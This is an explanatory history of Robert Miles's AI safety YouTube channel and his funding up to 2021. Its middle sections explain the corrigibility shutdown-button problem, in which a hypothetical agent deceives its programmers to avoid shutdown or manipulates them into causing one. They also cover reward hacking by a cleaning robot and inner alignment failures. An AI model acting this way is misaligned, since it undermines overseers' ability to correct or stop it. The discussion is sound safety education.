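# The founding and early years of Robert Miles's AI safety YouTube channel, 2017–2021

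## From Nottingham and Computerphile to full-time explanation

Robert Miles is British and makes educational videos about AI safety, the research that tries to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. He studied computer science at the University of Nottingham, became known through Computerphile, a YouTube channel on computing that Sean Riley films, and started his own channel in 2017. His main subject is AI alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue the goals its makers intend. His early videos usually discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a thought experiment, meaning a hypothetical system that could act competently across as wide a range of tasks as a person can.

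Few people worked on AI safety when Miles came to it, and he remembers university computer science hardly discussing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was one of the few places working on it. Its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) presents the concern in roughly the form he would have encountered. It argues that human intelligence let people develop tools and strategies for controlling their surroundings. A machine smarter than the best human brains in practically every field could presumably do the same, so its builders should be careful before making one.

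### A doctorate as the way in

The fullest account of how Miles chose his career is the one he gave many years later to the podcast host Liron Shapira in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*. As an undergraduate he became interested in AI and concluded that AGI was possible, would probably arrive in his lifetime, and would go badly by default. He therefore thought this was the most important problem he could work on. According to the show notes for Soroush Pour's interview *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, recorded in November 2023, the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, first convinced him to take AI safety seriously.

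Miles says he then went on to a PhD because he would need to be a researcher to solve the problem, and a doctorate is the vocational training for researchers. He also admits that the choice let him avoid thinking about what he wanted to do.

According to Shapira's introduction, Miles dropped out in 2011 to focus entirely on AI safety communication, but that date is very doubtful.

His name is on two papers from 2013. One of them, *Towards a method of identifying the causes of poor user experience*, examines why some websites are unpleasant to use. Miles was first author, followed by Julie Greensmith, Holger Schnädelbach and Jonathan Garibaldi, and the paper appeared at a UK workshop on computational intelligence in Guildford that September. The bibliographic record gives his name as Robert S. K. Miles, and the YouTuber's Twitter handle is "robertskmiles", so they are probably the same person.

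The other paper, *User requirements for the development of Smartphone self-reporting applications in healthcare*, by Craven, Selvarajah and colleagues, lists Robert Miles in Nottingham's School of Computer Science, again alongside Schnädelbach. According to its acknowledgements, the two men's part in the work was supported by studentship money that Xerox's research centre in Grenoble gave to the university's Mixed Reality Laboratory. That part was a pilot study of eleven men with mild asthma, who borrowed smartphones and were supposed to fill in a health questionnaire every weekday evening for two weeks. In the second week they also measured their blood oxygen and how hard they could breathe out. On average they completed about half the diary entries, and nobody completed all ten days. Miles had chosen his doctorate as a route to solving AGI, but during it he worked on asthma diaries and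 irritating web pages. He told Shapira that his PhD was in AI, though not in neural networks.

A paper can come out after its author has left a university, but the asthma paper cites a web page accessed in December 2012, which puts the writing well after 2011. Computerphile is stronger evidence against a 2011 departure. TheTVDB, an episode database, dates the channel's first upload to April 15, 2013. Later in the same interview, Shapira himself describes Miles as making Computerphile videos while working toward the PhD, and Miles doesn't correct him. If that is right, Miles was still a doctoral student in 2013 or later. The year he left remains unknown, and 2011 may be a mistaken reference to some other milestone.

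### The stamp collector and other Computerphile videos

Miles was one of several presenters on Computerphile, and by 2015 he was using the channel to talk about the dangers of general AI. He began with the idea of generality in *Holy Grail of AI*, which Episode Calendar dates to May 1, 2015, discussing why artificial intelligence could not do what humans can. He presented the stamp collector on June 17 in Computerphile's *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2015). Computerphile's *Why Asimov's Laws of Robotics Don't Work* (2015), from November 6, dealt with the hope that three or four simple rules, like those in Isaac Asimov's stories, would keep robots safe. In Computerphile's *AI Safety* (2016), from February 3, Miles argued that people should work out the safety before they work out the AI.

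The stamp collector is the most important example because much of the later material builds on the same kind of machine. A man who collects stamps builds a device to get him more of them. It has an internet connection and an accurate model of the world. For every sequence of data it could send out over the next year, the device predicts how many stamps the man would own at the end. It then sends the sequence with the highest predicted number.

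Most sequences are noise and bring in no stamps. Some place bids on an auction site and bring in a few dozen, which is what the collector was hoping for. But a sequence that gets other collectors to give up their albums scores higher, and one that hijacks the world's printers to print stamps scores higher again. Stamps are made of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, and people are mostly made of the same elements, so a sequence could score even higher by using people as raw material.

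Miles's point was that it is a mistake to assume a general artificial intelligence would resemble a human one. The device need not be angry, conscious or anything like a human mind to behave this way. The collector asked for stamps and left out everything else he cared about, and a strong enough search will find ways to exploit those omissions. The device is impossible as described, because no real machine has a perfect model of the world or can check every option. The example isolates one danger, a goal that omits things, and leaves open how closely any real system would resemble the device.

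### The word "corrigibility"

The stamp machine can't collect more stamps without power, so any plan that keeps the power on will score better than one that doesn't. This is a problem for the obvious solution of switching it off. Researchers use the word "corrigible", which Miles suggested, for a system that lets people correct it or switch it off without resistance.

In May 2014, before any of the videos just described, Miles proposed the name "Corrigible Reasoning" in a Facebook thread of Yudkowsky's, from the dictionary sense of corrigible as capable of being corrected. On October 18 of that year, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced *Corrigibility* (2015), a report by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong on what the institute called a new problem area. They presented it at a workshop in Austin, Texas, the following January. *Corrigibility* uses Miles's phrase "corrigible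 reasoning" several times but does not mention him, even in the acknowledgements.

The evidence that Miles coined "corrigibility" therefore comes from other people. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes in his blog post *Corrigibility* (2017) that Yudkowsky introduced the concept and Miles named it. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-making fund in the effective altruism movement, calls it "a term Rob came up with" in the fund's *April 2019* (2019). Yudkowsky at one point remembered coining the word himself, but gave way when somebody produced the Facebook comment. It seems, then, that Miles coined the word for an idea that came from Yudkowsky and his colleagues.

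Corrigibility requires more than an off switch. Soares and colleagues ask that a corrigible system tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair its safety measures when they break, or at least report the fault, and any new systems it builds must be corrigible too.

"Corrigibility" uses a toy case with three steps to show why it is hard to build an agent that lets its programmers shut it down. The agent acts, observes whether the programmers press a shutdown button, and then acts again. The programmers have one scoring rule for normal work, $U_N$, which may contain mistakes, and another, $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. The natural way to combine them is to use $U_S$ if the button is pressed and $U_N$ if it isn't. Whether the agent has an incentive to cause or prevent the button press then depends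 on the size of the reward for shutting down.

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose that normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 0, and the programmers have an even chance of pressing the button. An agent that behaves honestly can expect a score of 5. If it could deceive the programmers, reducing the value of its work to 9 but cutting the chance of a press to one in ten, it would expect 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, so it deceives them. Now raise the reward for shutting down to 20. Honest behaviour brings 15, but alarming the programmers so that they press the button nine times in ten brings 18.9, even if this also reduces the value of its work to 9. The agent now misbehaves in order to be shut down. At a reward of exactly 10, neither trick improves its expected score. Soares and colleagues prove the general result that a low enough reward makes it worthwhile to prevent a press,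 and a high enough reward makes it worthwhile to cause one.

So the reward has to balance, and has to stay balanced as the agent's prospects change. The paper does this by adding a correction to the shutdown score, which depends on the agent's first action $a_1$:

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

The agent receives compensation equal to the value it would have expected from continuing, minus the value it expects from shutting down. It then has no incentive to change the probability that its shutdown button is pressed. This approach fails in two ways, although it appears to work.

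The first failure concerns the machines that the agent builds. If the agent is writing software for heavy construction equipment, it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make that equipment obey the shutdown button, because the correction makes up for any loss it would suffer in a shutdown.

In the other, stranger failure, the agent arranges its own shutdown. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent values each action as though the button will stay unpressed, so it can raise that value by building a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means heads, and the agent values the plan at 10, even though the arm doesn't make heads any more likely.

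Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalized for deceiving people would search for ways of misleading its programmers that fall outside the definition of deception. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They acknowledge that they found no solution.

Christiano disagreed about how bad this is. In his post, he describes a different kind of agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. Such an agent turns off because the overseer wants it off, with no delicate balancing of rewards, and he thought that even an imperfect version would tend to build more corrigible successors. Yudkowsky worried that a system might seem corrigible while it was weak but behave quite differently once it was cleverer, a concern Christiano addresses in a postscript. They mainly disagree about whether a machine can safely learn corrigibility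 from examples, or whether people must first be able to write it down and check it.

### "Very gradually"

By 2014, Miles was following the research closely enough to name one of its problems, and a year later he was explaining the field to a large audience. He told Shapira that the idea of explaining things for a living came "very gradually", and his account doesn't include a moment when he decided to give up research.

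Miles says that at first he was naively pointing at something enormous that nobody around him was talking about. After a few Computerphile videos, he had some indication that he was good at explaining technical ideas. His view of himself also changed when he heard that being good at something feels like everyone else being inexplicably bad at it. He had noticed people fumbling technical explanations for no reason he could see, and concluded that he must be good at them. Some of the skill came from practice, since he had spent a lot of time answering strangers' questions on Reddit's science and computing forums. His one firm rule is that simplifying never requires a false sentence. Eventually, with the Computerphile videos doing well, it occurred to him that his own channel would start with viewers who already knew him.

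This is one man's recollection, told with hindsight, but the dates support it. The two papers are from 2013, the word from 2014, the four videos from 2015 and 2016, and the new channel from 2017. By the spring of 2019, Habryka could describe him as the first skilled person in his community to work full-time on producing video.

Even then, Miles had not quite chosen explanation over research. He listed three goals for the videos in his application to the Long-Term Future Fund that year, one of which was to make himself read the papers and textbooks properly so that he could "become a technical AIS researcher in future".

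## The launch and the first videos of 2017

When Miles launched his own channel in 2017, he already had an audience from Computerphile, where viewers had watched him explain things like the stamp collector. He told Shapira that starting the channel "was not a risk at all". He mentioned it on Computerphile, and he thinks it had a thousand subscribers before it had a thousand views in total.

Miles recalled the figure years later and qualified it with "I think." A thousand subscribers addressed only the risk that nobody would watch, and didn't give him an income, because subscribing on YouTube is free.

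In the channel's description, Miles promises videos about AI safety research "for everyone". He writes that AGI is only a matter of time and could go badly wrong in many ways, and that the channel covers research on foreseeing those problems, not science fiction. The copy of the description on Upcarta, a web directory, is undated, so he may have written it after 2017, but it fits the videos he made that year. His early videos include *Respectability*, *What Can AGI Do? I/O and Speed*, and a series on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues.

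Miles explained why he uses YouTube in a 2021 interview for Clearer Thinking, *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)*. He thinks people misreport where they get their ideas. Somebody who has watched a video about a book will cite the book in conversation, because it is the more impressive source. Miles doesn't blame anyone for this and says he does it himself. He thinks it leads everyone to overestimate the influence of books and underestimate that of videos, blog posts and tweets. In his view, this makes YouTube a neglected place to explain research, open to anyone willing to "take a bit of a status hit".

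### *Respectability*

*Respectability* was about AI safety's standing among researchers, which was a problem for the field in 2017. The evidence then available about that standing was mixed.

One sign of support was an open letter from January 2015 calling for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed. They included Stuart Russell, a professor of AI at Berkeley, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, Peter Norvig of Google and all three founders of DeepMind. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed too, but neither was an AI researcher, so their signatures are weaker evidence of opinion inside the field.

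On the other side, Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, described watching all four of the White House's symposia on AI in the summer of 2016 and said that researchers often got up to insist that the talks should only be about short-term issues. Conn worked for the Future of Life Institute, which takes the long-term issues seriously, and was giving an impression rather than a count. Still, Conn's account suggests that the letter hadn't settled the matter.

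*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out that same summer, with authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. That gave the field some prestige, but Amodei and colleagues wrote that a productive discussion of accidents doesn't require extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, and that invoking them can lead to needless speculation. Google's *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), the company's announcement of the paper, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". A viewer could fairly conclude that serious people were now working on AI safety, but not that they all shared Miles's view of AGI.

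The support of respected people can be a good reason to believe something, and a calculation with invented numbers shows when. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a one in ten chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, then learns that a respected computer scientist has signed a letter saying it is. If such a person would sign 60% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, the signature triples the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. A second signature from someone who thought it through independently would triple the odds again, raising the probability to 50%. But if the second scientist signed only because the first one did, the viewer should stay at 25%.

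The 2015 letter is weaker evidence than this for two reasons. It called for more research, which a scientist can support while thinking the danger is small. It also listed the people who agreed, without recording how many declined to sign.

Miles has elsewhere explained when he thinks it makes sense to rely on other people's beliefs. He says "My doctor says this medicine will help me" is a good argument because the doctor has evidence that the patient lacks, and the patient has some reason to trust the doctor's judgement. In that situation it's fair to ask whether the expert's thinking is biased, but someone who can look at the evidence directly doesn't need to rely on the expert. As an example, Miles imagines the world's most optimistic man saying on a sunny day that the weather is lovely. It would be silly to doubt the sunshine just because the man always says that.

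Most viewers in 2017 could probably follow the stamp collector argument but not judge whether real systems would ever work that way.

Respectability is more useful for answering people who dismiss the subject without hearing the arguments. According to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from 2025, critics used to reject worries about superintelligence because they lacked mainstream scientific support. Anyone who makes that objection accepts that expert opinion counts, so a list of worried experts is a fair answer. Respectability also makes the worry easier to voice. That was an explicit aim of Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which collected signatures partly so that everyone would know how many experts were concerned.

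### *What Can AGI Do? I/O and Speed*

*What Can AGI Do? I/O and Speed* gives two reasons to doubt the common view that a machine as clever as a person would be about as useful, or as dangerous, as one more person. The reasons are its input and output ("I/O") and its running speed. The numbers in the reconstruction of the argument below are invented and aren't Miles's.

People are slow at getting information in and out of their heads. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word book takes nearly seven hours to read. Typing it at 40 words a minute takes about 42 hours. An ordinary fast internet connection can transmit it in a few thousandths of a second. An AGI would already be a computer program, so it wouldn't need eyes and fingers to access other programs.

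A program can also think faster without being any cleverer. If a program thinks as well as a person, the same program on a computer a thousand times faster will have the same thoughts, but get through a year's worth in under nine hours.

The two advantages are worth much more together than apart. Take a job that costs a person 60 hours of thinking and 40 hours of reading and typing:

| What changes | Thinking | Reading and typing | Total | Times faster |
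|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 hours | 40 hours | 100 hours | 1 |
| Thinking is 100 times faster | 0.6 hours | 40 hours | 40.6 hours | about 2.5 |
| Reading and typing are 100 times faster | 60 hours | 0.4 hours | 60.4 hours | about 1.7 |
| Both | 0.6 hours | 0.4 hours | 1 hour | 100 |

With only one of the improvements, the machine spends nearly all its time on the part that is still slow.

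The argument's biggest assumption is that nothing else in the job takes time. If the job also includes a 20-hour chemical reaction, the person takes 120 hours and the machine takes 21. The machine is then less than six times faster, and speeding it up further can't bring the total below 20 hours. Testing a drug involves a lot of this waiting, while writing software or proving theorems involves little.

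The argument also depends on the assumptions that human-level thinking can run on a computer and that faster hardware is available. The first AGI might need every chip its makers own just to think as fast as a person. The few thousandths of a second are also only a lower limit on how long reading a book takes, because they cover transferring the text but not understanding it.

A more interesting objection is that time doesn't always make up for talent. A mediocre mathematician with a thousand years to work might never find what a great one finds in a week. But the argument only requires that more hours bring more results in enough valuable work, and a lot of work is like that.

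In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's "Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2" (November 2026). The argument should work best for proofs, since they require no laboratory work, though part of the gain may have come from using many agents at once rather than from the speed of each one.

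Speed also makes a system harder to supervise. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes this point on another episode of Clearer Thinking by imagining himself running a thousand times faster than his boss. An hour's wait for feedback would feel to him like about six weeks. Even if he wanted to be a good employee, he would be tempted to guess what his boss wanted and carry on.

### The series on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

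Miles made a series on the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for viewers with little or no technical background. The series is roughly about machines that have to guess what people want. He also introduced the paper on Computerphile, in a nine-minute video that TheTVDB's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety (Paper)* (2020) dates to June 16, 2017. According to the blurb there, AI safety "isn't just Rob Miles' hobby horse", so respectability was part of the paper's appeal.

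Amodei and colleagues define accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and illustrate them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. They sort five problems by where the design goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from giving the system the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is needed when the right objective is impractical to check often. Safe exploration concerns what happens while the system learns, and distributional shift concerns what happens when its surroundings don't match its training. In the Computerphile video, which VoiceTube has transcribed, Miles discusses all five with his interviewer, mostly using different examples.

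| Problem | The paper's cleaning robot | The Computerphile conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker | A robot makes the tea but runs over a baby |
| Avoiding reward hacking | Switches off its vision so that it finds no mess | A system optimizes exactly what its designer wrote, which isn't what the designer meant |
| Scalable oversight | Must treat stray phones and sweet wrappers differently, but can't keep asking | Someone in a new job decides what to ask the supervisor |
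| Safe exploration | Can try out mopping strategies, but not a wet mop in a socket | Some things, like nuclear war, are too dangerous to try even once |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Takes habits from an office to a factory floor | An old satnav thinks the car is doing 70 miles an hour across a ploughed field |

Miles's explanation of side effects shows how he turned technical writing into speech. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest. Miles says the robot does what you asked, "but in the process of doing that" it also does things you don't want. He connects this to the stamp collector and to a tea-making robot from an earlier video, so regular viewers already know two examples before he introduces the term.

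The translation loses very little, although the baby is a slightly worse example than the vase because any designer would remember to forbid running over babies. Amodei and colleagues chose something a designer might forget, and their point is that an office contains far too many such objects to list.

In the nine-minute video, Miles mentions that the paper suggests approaches to each problem but doesn't go through them. A series could cover them, and the approaches to side effects show why the problem is hard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tea is worth 10 points and the robot loses 0.1 points for each second of delay. Going around the vase takes two seconds longer, so the robot scores 0.2 points more by smashing it, because its instructions give vases no value.

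An obvious fix is to penalize change. The designer can subtract a penalty that grows with the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the room's current state, $s_i$, and its starting state, $s_0$. Say the robot loses one point for every object broken or out of place. Smashing the vase now loses the robot 1 point and gains it 0.2, so it goes around the vase.

Then a colleague comes in and moves four chairs for a meeting. The room is now four points further from its starting state, and the robot can recover those points by returning the chairs, or avoid losing them by keeping the colleague out. A robot meant to have little effect on the world therefore has a reason to stop other people from changing things.

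The paper next suggests comparing the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. The colleague would have moved the chairs anyway, so they no longer count against the robot. But "doing nothing" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps going. The distance is also hard to measure, since a spinning fan could count as either a constant part of the room or something always changing.

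Amodei and colleagues also consider penalizing a robot for getting into a position where it could cause side effects, such as by carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One measure that seems promising for this is empowerment, which is roughly the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of actions could carry about what happens next. A robot locked in a small room has less empowerment than one that has the key.

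Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control things, but not how much those things matter. A button that cuts the power to a million homes offers two options, press or don't press, so it gives at most one bit of empowerment. The robot would get the maximum score if someone harmlessly wrote down everything it did. A robot penalized for empowerment might even break the vase to lose the option of breaking it later.

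Reward hacking is also hard to fix simply. A designer might notice that offices usually end up cleaner when more bleach is used, and reward the robot for using bleach. The robot can then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Capping the reward would prevent some extreme schemes, but a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can still collect the maximum by closing its eyes. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests planting loopholes as tripwires that would shut the robot down if it used one, but notes that a sufficiently capable robot might recognize the trap. It says that fully solving the problem "seems very difficult".

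On Computerphile, Miles was more upbeat. He said the paper's suggestions might be doable in "a year or two" with careful thought, and that the paper had already prompted new research in the year since it came out. He began to say that some of the problems had seen interesting solutions, then corrected himself and called them "early work".

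## Irregular uploads and who paid for them, 2018–2021

By 2020, Miles was publishing a video on his own channel about once every three months. The Long-Term Future Fund had just given him $60,000, which prompted readers of its September 2020 grant report to count his videos from the previous year. They found four on his channel and three for Computerphile, and one reader thought the grant was a lot of money for so few.

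His subjects had been changing too. In 2017 he was explaining the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In October 2018 he presented Computerphile's *AI & Logical Induction*, a twenty-minute video on a MIRI paper about giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone can prove them. On his own channel, he released *10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety* in 2020 and *Intro to AI Safety, Remastered* in 2021. He also made *The OTHER AI Alignment Problem*, about inner alignment, the problem that a trained system may learn a different goal from the one it was trained on.

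The idea comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Evan Hubinger, who worked on the paper, explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021). Training adjusts a model to do well on a scoring rule called a loss function. Matching that rule to what people want is the outer alignment problem. But the model may pursue an objective of its own, and matching that objective to the rule is the inner alignment problem.

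Suppose a company trains a robot to throw away rubbish in offices where everything on the floor is rubbish. The scoring rule is correct: it gives points for binning rubbish and penalties for binning anything else. The robot could still learn the goal of clearing the floor, because that earns the same points in every office it trains in. When it is moved to a workshop where people leave tools on the floor, it bins the tools. This is a nasty kind of distributional shift, one of the five problems from 2016, because the robot is still competent but pursues the wrong goal. A better scoring rule wouldn't have helped, since the existing one already penalised binning tools.

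### A "very sporadic" schedule

In his May 2021 interview with Clearer Thinking, Miles said he ran the channel "pretty poorly" and blamed perfectionism for its "very sporadic release schedule". He wanted each video to be the best one on its subject, and he saw no reason to make one if he would already recommend someone else's. So he worked slowly and sometimes threw a video out partway through.

The rule was probably easier to satisfy than it sounds. In 2019 Habryka, the fund manager who recommended both of Miles's grants, knew of nobody else working on the long-term future who had put much effort into getting good at video. Miles can't have had much competition on many topics, so it was mostly his own standard that slowed him down. The rule also doesn't account for viewers who would never have come across the best video but might have seen his.

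Miles's perfectionism and his other work both contributed to the gaps. He ran a podcast version of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a summary of recent research, and helped organizations such as MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute explain their work. One reader of the 2020 report suspected that the pandemic had slowed everybody down that year.

### Advertising and patronage

Miles could upload irregularly because he didn't depend on YouTube for money. He told Clearer Thinking that it was "not a source of income for me" and that he thought of it as free video hosting. He credited this freedom to the Long-Term Future Fund and to his supporters on Patreon, a website where viewers pay creators directly, usually every month.

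Miles defends this arrangement by comparing YouTube to television. A television channel that depends on advertising needs as many viewers as possible and has little incentive to explain science well. Public broadcasters like the BBC and PBS have a different business model, so their documentaries can be much better. Miles thinks advertising creates the same problem on YouTube. He sees Patreon as partly a return to the way artists used to support themselves, but with many people paying a little instead of a few rich patrons paying a lot.

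In the same interview, though, Miles says that people overestimate how much an explainer has to simplify, and that there is real demand for detailed, high-quality explanation. If he is right, advertising would pay for some of that too.

Advertising would pay very badly for slow work, though. At an invented rate of $3 per thousand views, earning $60,000 in a year would take 20 million views, or five million for each of four new videos. In 2021 Spencer Greenberg, who was interviewing Miles, was astounded that some of Miles's videos had close to one million. Older videos would keep earning something, but probably not enough to close the gap. Patronage may therefore have mattered more for Miles's pace than for the depth of his explanations.

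Irregular uploads probably limited the channel's reach. Miles said that YouTube wants creators to upload very regularly and is much less concerned about quality. If so, a channel that posts nothing for three months will lose some potential viewers, and Miles accepted that.

The people funding Miles already thought that AI safety was important, whereas most advertisers don't care whether a video about AI is right. Patronage gave him little financial reason to chase a mass audience, but also little reason to tell his supporters that they were worrying too much.

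It is unclear how much his patrons paid. About a hundred of them had joined his Discord chat server by May 2021, so he had at least that many. If a hundred people each gave $5 a month, a figure made up for illustration, they would provide $6,000 a year, or a tenth of the 2020 grant. Some patrons probably never joined the server, and the real amount could have been several times higher.

### The 2019 grant and the RAISE request

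Miles said in a comment on Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025) that he paid for the work himself at first. He thought he had started asking for money in 2018 and had received about $40,000 for a year. He wasn't sure of the details, but he was close. The Long-Term Future Fund paid him $39,000 in March 2019 and published its reasons that April. He had also applied in the fund's previous round.

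That earlier application was for a collaboration in which Miles would have produced videos for RAISE, a project to develop a course on AI safety. Habryka didn't think this was the best use of Miles's talent, and he was sceptical of what RAISE was trying to build. He wanted Miles to make his own videos and help other organizations with theirs.

Even so, Habryka didn't make dropping RAISE a condition of the 2019 grant. He was relying mainly on Miles's judgement, and Miles could keep working on the course if he thought it was the most valuable thing he could do. Apart from legal requirements, the only restriction was that Miles spend the money in some way on the project he had applied for, which the fund listed as "Producing video content on AI alignment". The published terms didn't require a particular number of videos.

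In the application, Miles listed three goals. He wanted to show intelligent, technically minded young people that AI safety was a real and growing field, with fascinating unsolved problems and jobs to apply for. He wanted to give people already in the field something to share, so that they wouldn't have to explain every idea themselves or send their friends technical documents that nobody would read. He also wanted to become a technical researcher later.

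The third goal is in some tension with the other two, because if Miles had become a full-time researcher, the field might have lost the only person Habryka knew with this skill. Habryka doesn't discuss that possibility in his write-up, where he treats Miles as a very good maker of videos.

Habryka gave several reasons for the grant. He thought video was a valuable way to explain ideas, citing Khan Academy and the YouTube channels 3Blue1Brown and CGP Grey as the best examples. He liked that Miles presented alignment mainly as a problem in computer science, which made it relevant to a technical audience's work, and that he didn't turn it into a fight between good and bad researchers. Habryka was also confident that Miles wouldn't do anything rash on his own, because Miles talked to people at places like DeepMind and MIRI about which concepts needed better explanations.

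Most of all, Habryka approved of Miles's aim to interest future researchers. He thought Miles didn't sacrifice the quality of an explanation to get more views.

These reasons come from an advocate, because the fund asked whichever manager was most excited about a grant to write it up. Habryka watched the work closely and was often blunt about his doubts. In the same report, he said he disagreed with the research direction of another person he was funding. But he cared about how many viewers went on to do research, and the numbers he gave for Miles were view counts, which don't measure that.

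The timing may also have helped Miles, because the fund had more money than expected. It received about $715,000 after applications had closed, and the managers reopened the round for two more weeks. They gave $875,150 to 21 recipients, with about 4.5% going to Miles.

### The 2020 grant

The September 2020 grant was $60,000, about 50% more than the first. It was for "creating quality videos on AI safety" and for helping AI safety organizations with communication and the media. It was the largest grant to an individual among the eight in the fund's regular cycle. The fund's managers said they wanted to focus on individuals and small projects because ordinary donors can't easily fund them and large grant-makers were less active in that area.

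Habryka called the second grant mostly a renewal. He reprinted his reasons from 2019 and added that the audience had grown a great deal. Because the same manager made the same argument both times, the second grant is only weak additional evidence that the first was a good idea.

In his notes on another grant in that report, to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, he wrote that he believed Rohin Shah, a researcher there, had done more good by explaining research and building up the field than by producing new results. He thought this sort of work was especially neglected. Shah wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, which Miles was turning into a podcast.

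Habryka also described how the grant could do harm. If the field of AI alignment grew too quickly, coordination might become harder, bad ideas might spread, and too many people might join without the background or talent to contribute much. He estimated at least a 5% chance that growth was bad for the field at that time.

Whether that percentage justifies the grant depends on how bad the harm would be. If there is a 95% chance that growth is helpful and the grant does one unit of good, and a 5% chance that it does harm instead, the grant is worth making as long as the harm is less than 19 units, because 0.95 × 1 equals 0.05 × 19. Habryka didn't estimate the harm, but he clearly thought the odds favoured paying.

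He also expected Miles to change course if the outreach became more harmful than useful. That was a lot to ask of anyone, because Miles would have had to notice that the field was growing too fast and then cut back on the work he was being paid for. Nothing suggests he would have acted in bad faith, but people are generally slow to notice when their own work is doing harm.

### Was it too much for four videos?

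The reader who objected to the grant used the name So-Low Growth. They enjoyed the videos, but asked whether the money came with any requirements. They thought Miles's output was low for the investment, given that he also had Patreon income. They suggested that the fund could offer the $60,000 as a one-year job and find somebody who explained things equally well and produced far more.

Someone who worked at EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, replied that the count left out the podcast and the Computerphile videos. So-Low Growth wasn't impressed by the podcast, which they remembered as just Miles reading Shah's newsletter aloud.

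Another reader compared Miles's seven videos with the output of well-known explainers over the same year and concluded that seven was fairly standard. 3Blue1Brown and CGP Grey had each released ten highly produced videos, and Veritasium had released 14. The comparison overstates Miles's output, because three of his seven were for Computerphile, where Sean Riley does the filming. He made four for his own channel, less than half as many as any of the others. A third reader pointed out that 3Blue1Brown had averaged nearer 20 a year since 2015, so ten was low for that channel.

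The four videos came out before the $60,000 grant arrived. If the earlier $39,000 was meant to last a year, as Miles remembered, it covered roughly March 2019 to March 2020, only about half of the twelve months that the readers were counting. Dividing the new grant by the old videos gives $15,000 per video, but nobody had paid that amount for them.

Other replies discussed who else could do the job. One reader thought a replacement would need three to ten years to build a similar audience, and guessed that paying an established YouTuber to switch subjects instead would cost between $300,000 and $1 million a year at first. These are rough guesses, but a new hire would start with no viewers, while Miles had been building his audience since his early Computerphile days.

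The most convincing reply was that the fund's managers could choose only from the applications they had received, and none offered the same work at a faster pace. The right comparison was with the next-best application, which would have received the money otherwise. On that view, Miles's slow schedule was a reason to turn him down only if it made the grant worse than that alternative.

This works only while a fund waits for people to approach it. The managers said in the same report that they were considering advertising the kinds of work they wanted to support. If they had done that for video, the job So-Low Growth imagined would have become a real option. Even so, So-Low Growth eventually said they were "pretty convinced" by the replies.

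Miles later thought he had spent too little, writing in his 2025 comment, "In retrospect I clearly should have been spending more money!" He said that an AI research tool had put all the grants he had ever received at only about $300,000, less than he had expected. These two grants would be a third of that total.

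## The audience and the community around the channel to 2021

In his 2019 grant write-up, Habryka put the average video on Miles's own channel at about 20,000 views. In his second write-up, in the Long-Term Future Fund's September 2020 report, he wrote that the average seemed to have grown fivefold, with videos usually passing 100,000 views.

Habryka said that in 2019 Miles's Computerphile videos often got more than 100,000 views, even on topics like logical uncertainty and corrigibility. At that point Miles could expect several times as many viewers for a Computerphile appearance as for a video on his own channel. By 2020 his own channel had roughly reached the viewership his Computerphile videos had in 2019.

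The channel was probably reaching far more people in 2020 than in 2019, although Habryka's figures are rough because he didn't list the videos he was counting. Some of the growth may only reflect videos having had longer to collect views. A one-year-old video with 20,000 views in April 2019 would have about 48,000 by September 2020 if it kept attracting viewers at the same rate. That could explain a doubling but not a fivefold rise. One or two big hits could also have pulled up the average, but they wouldn't have taken most videos past 100,000.

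Even so, people have spent more time watching Miles on Computerphile than on his own channel. In his 2025 comment about his funding, he reported about 46 million minutes of viewing on his own channel and estimated 97 million for his Computerphile videos, leaving out a few that weren't really about AI. Computerphile therefore accounts for about two thirds of the total. These figures include several years after 2021, and the Computerphile videos started earlier, so the split in any one year could have been quite different.

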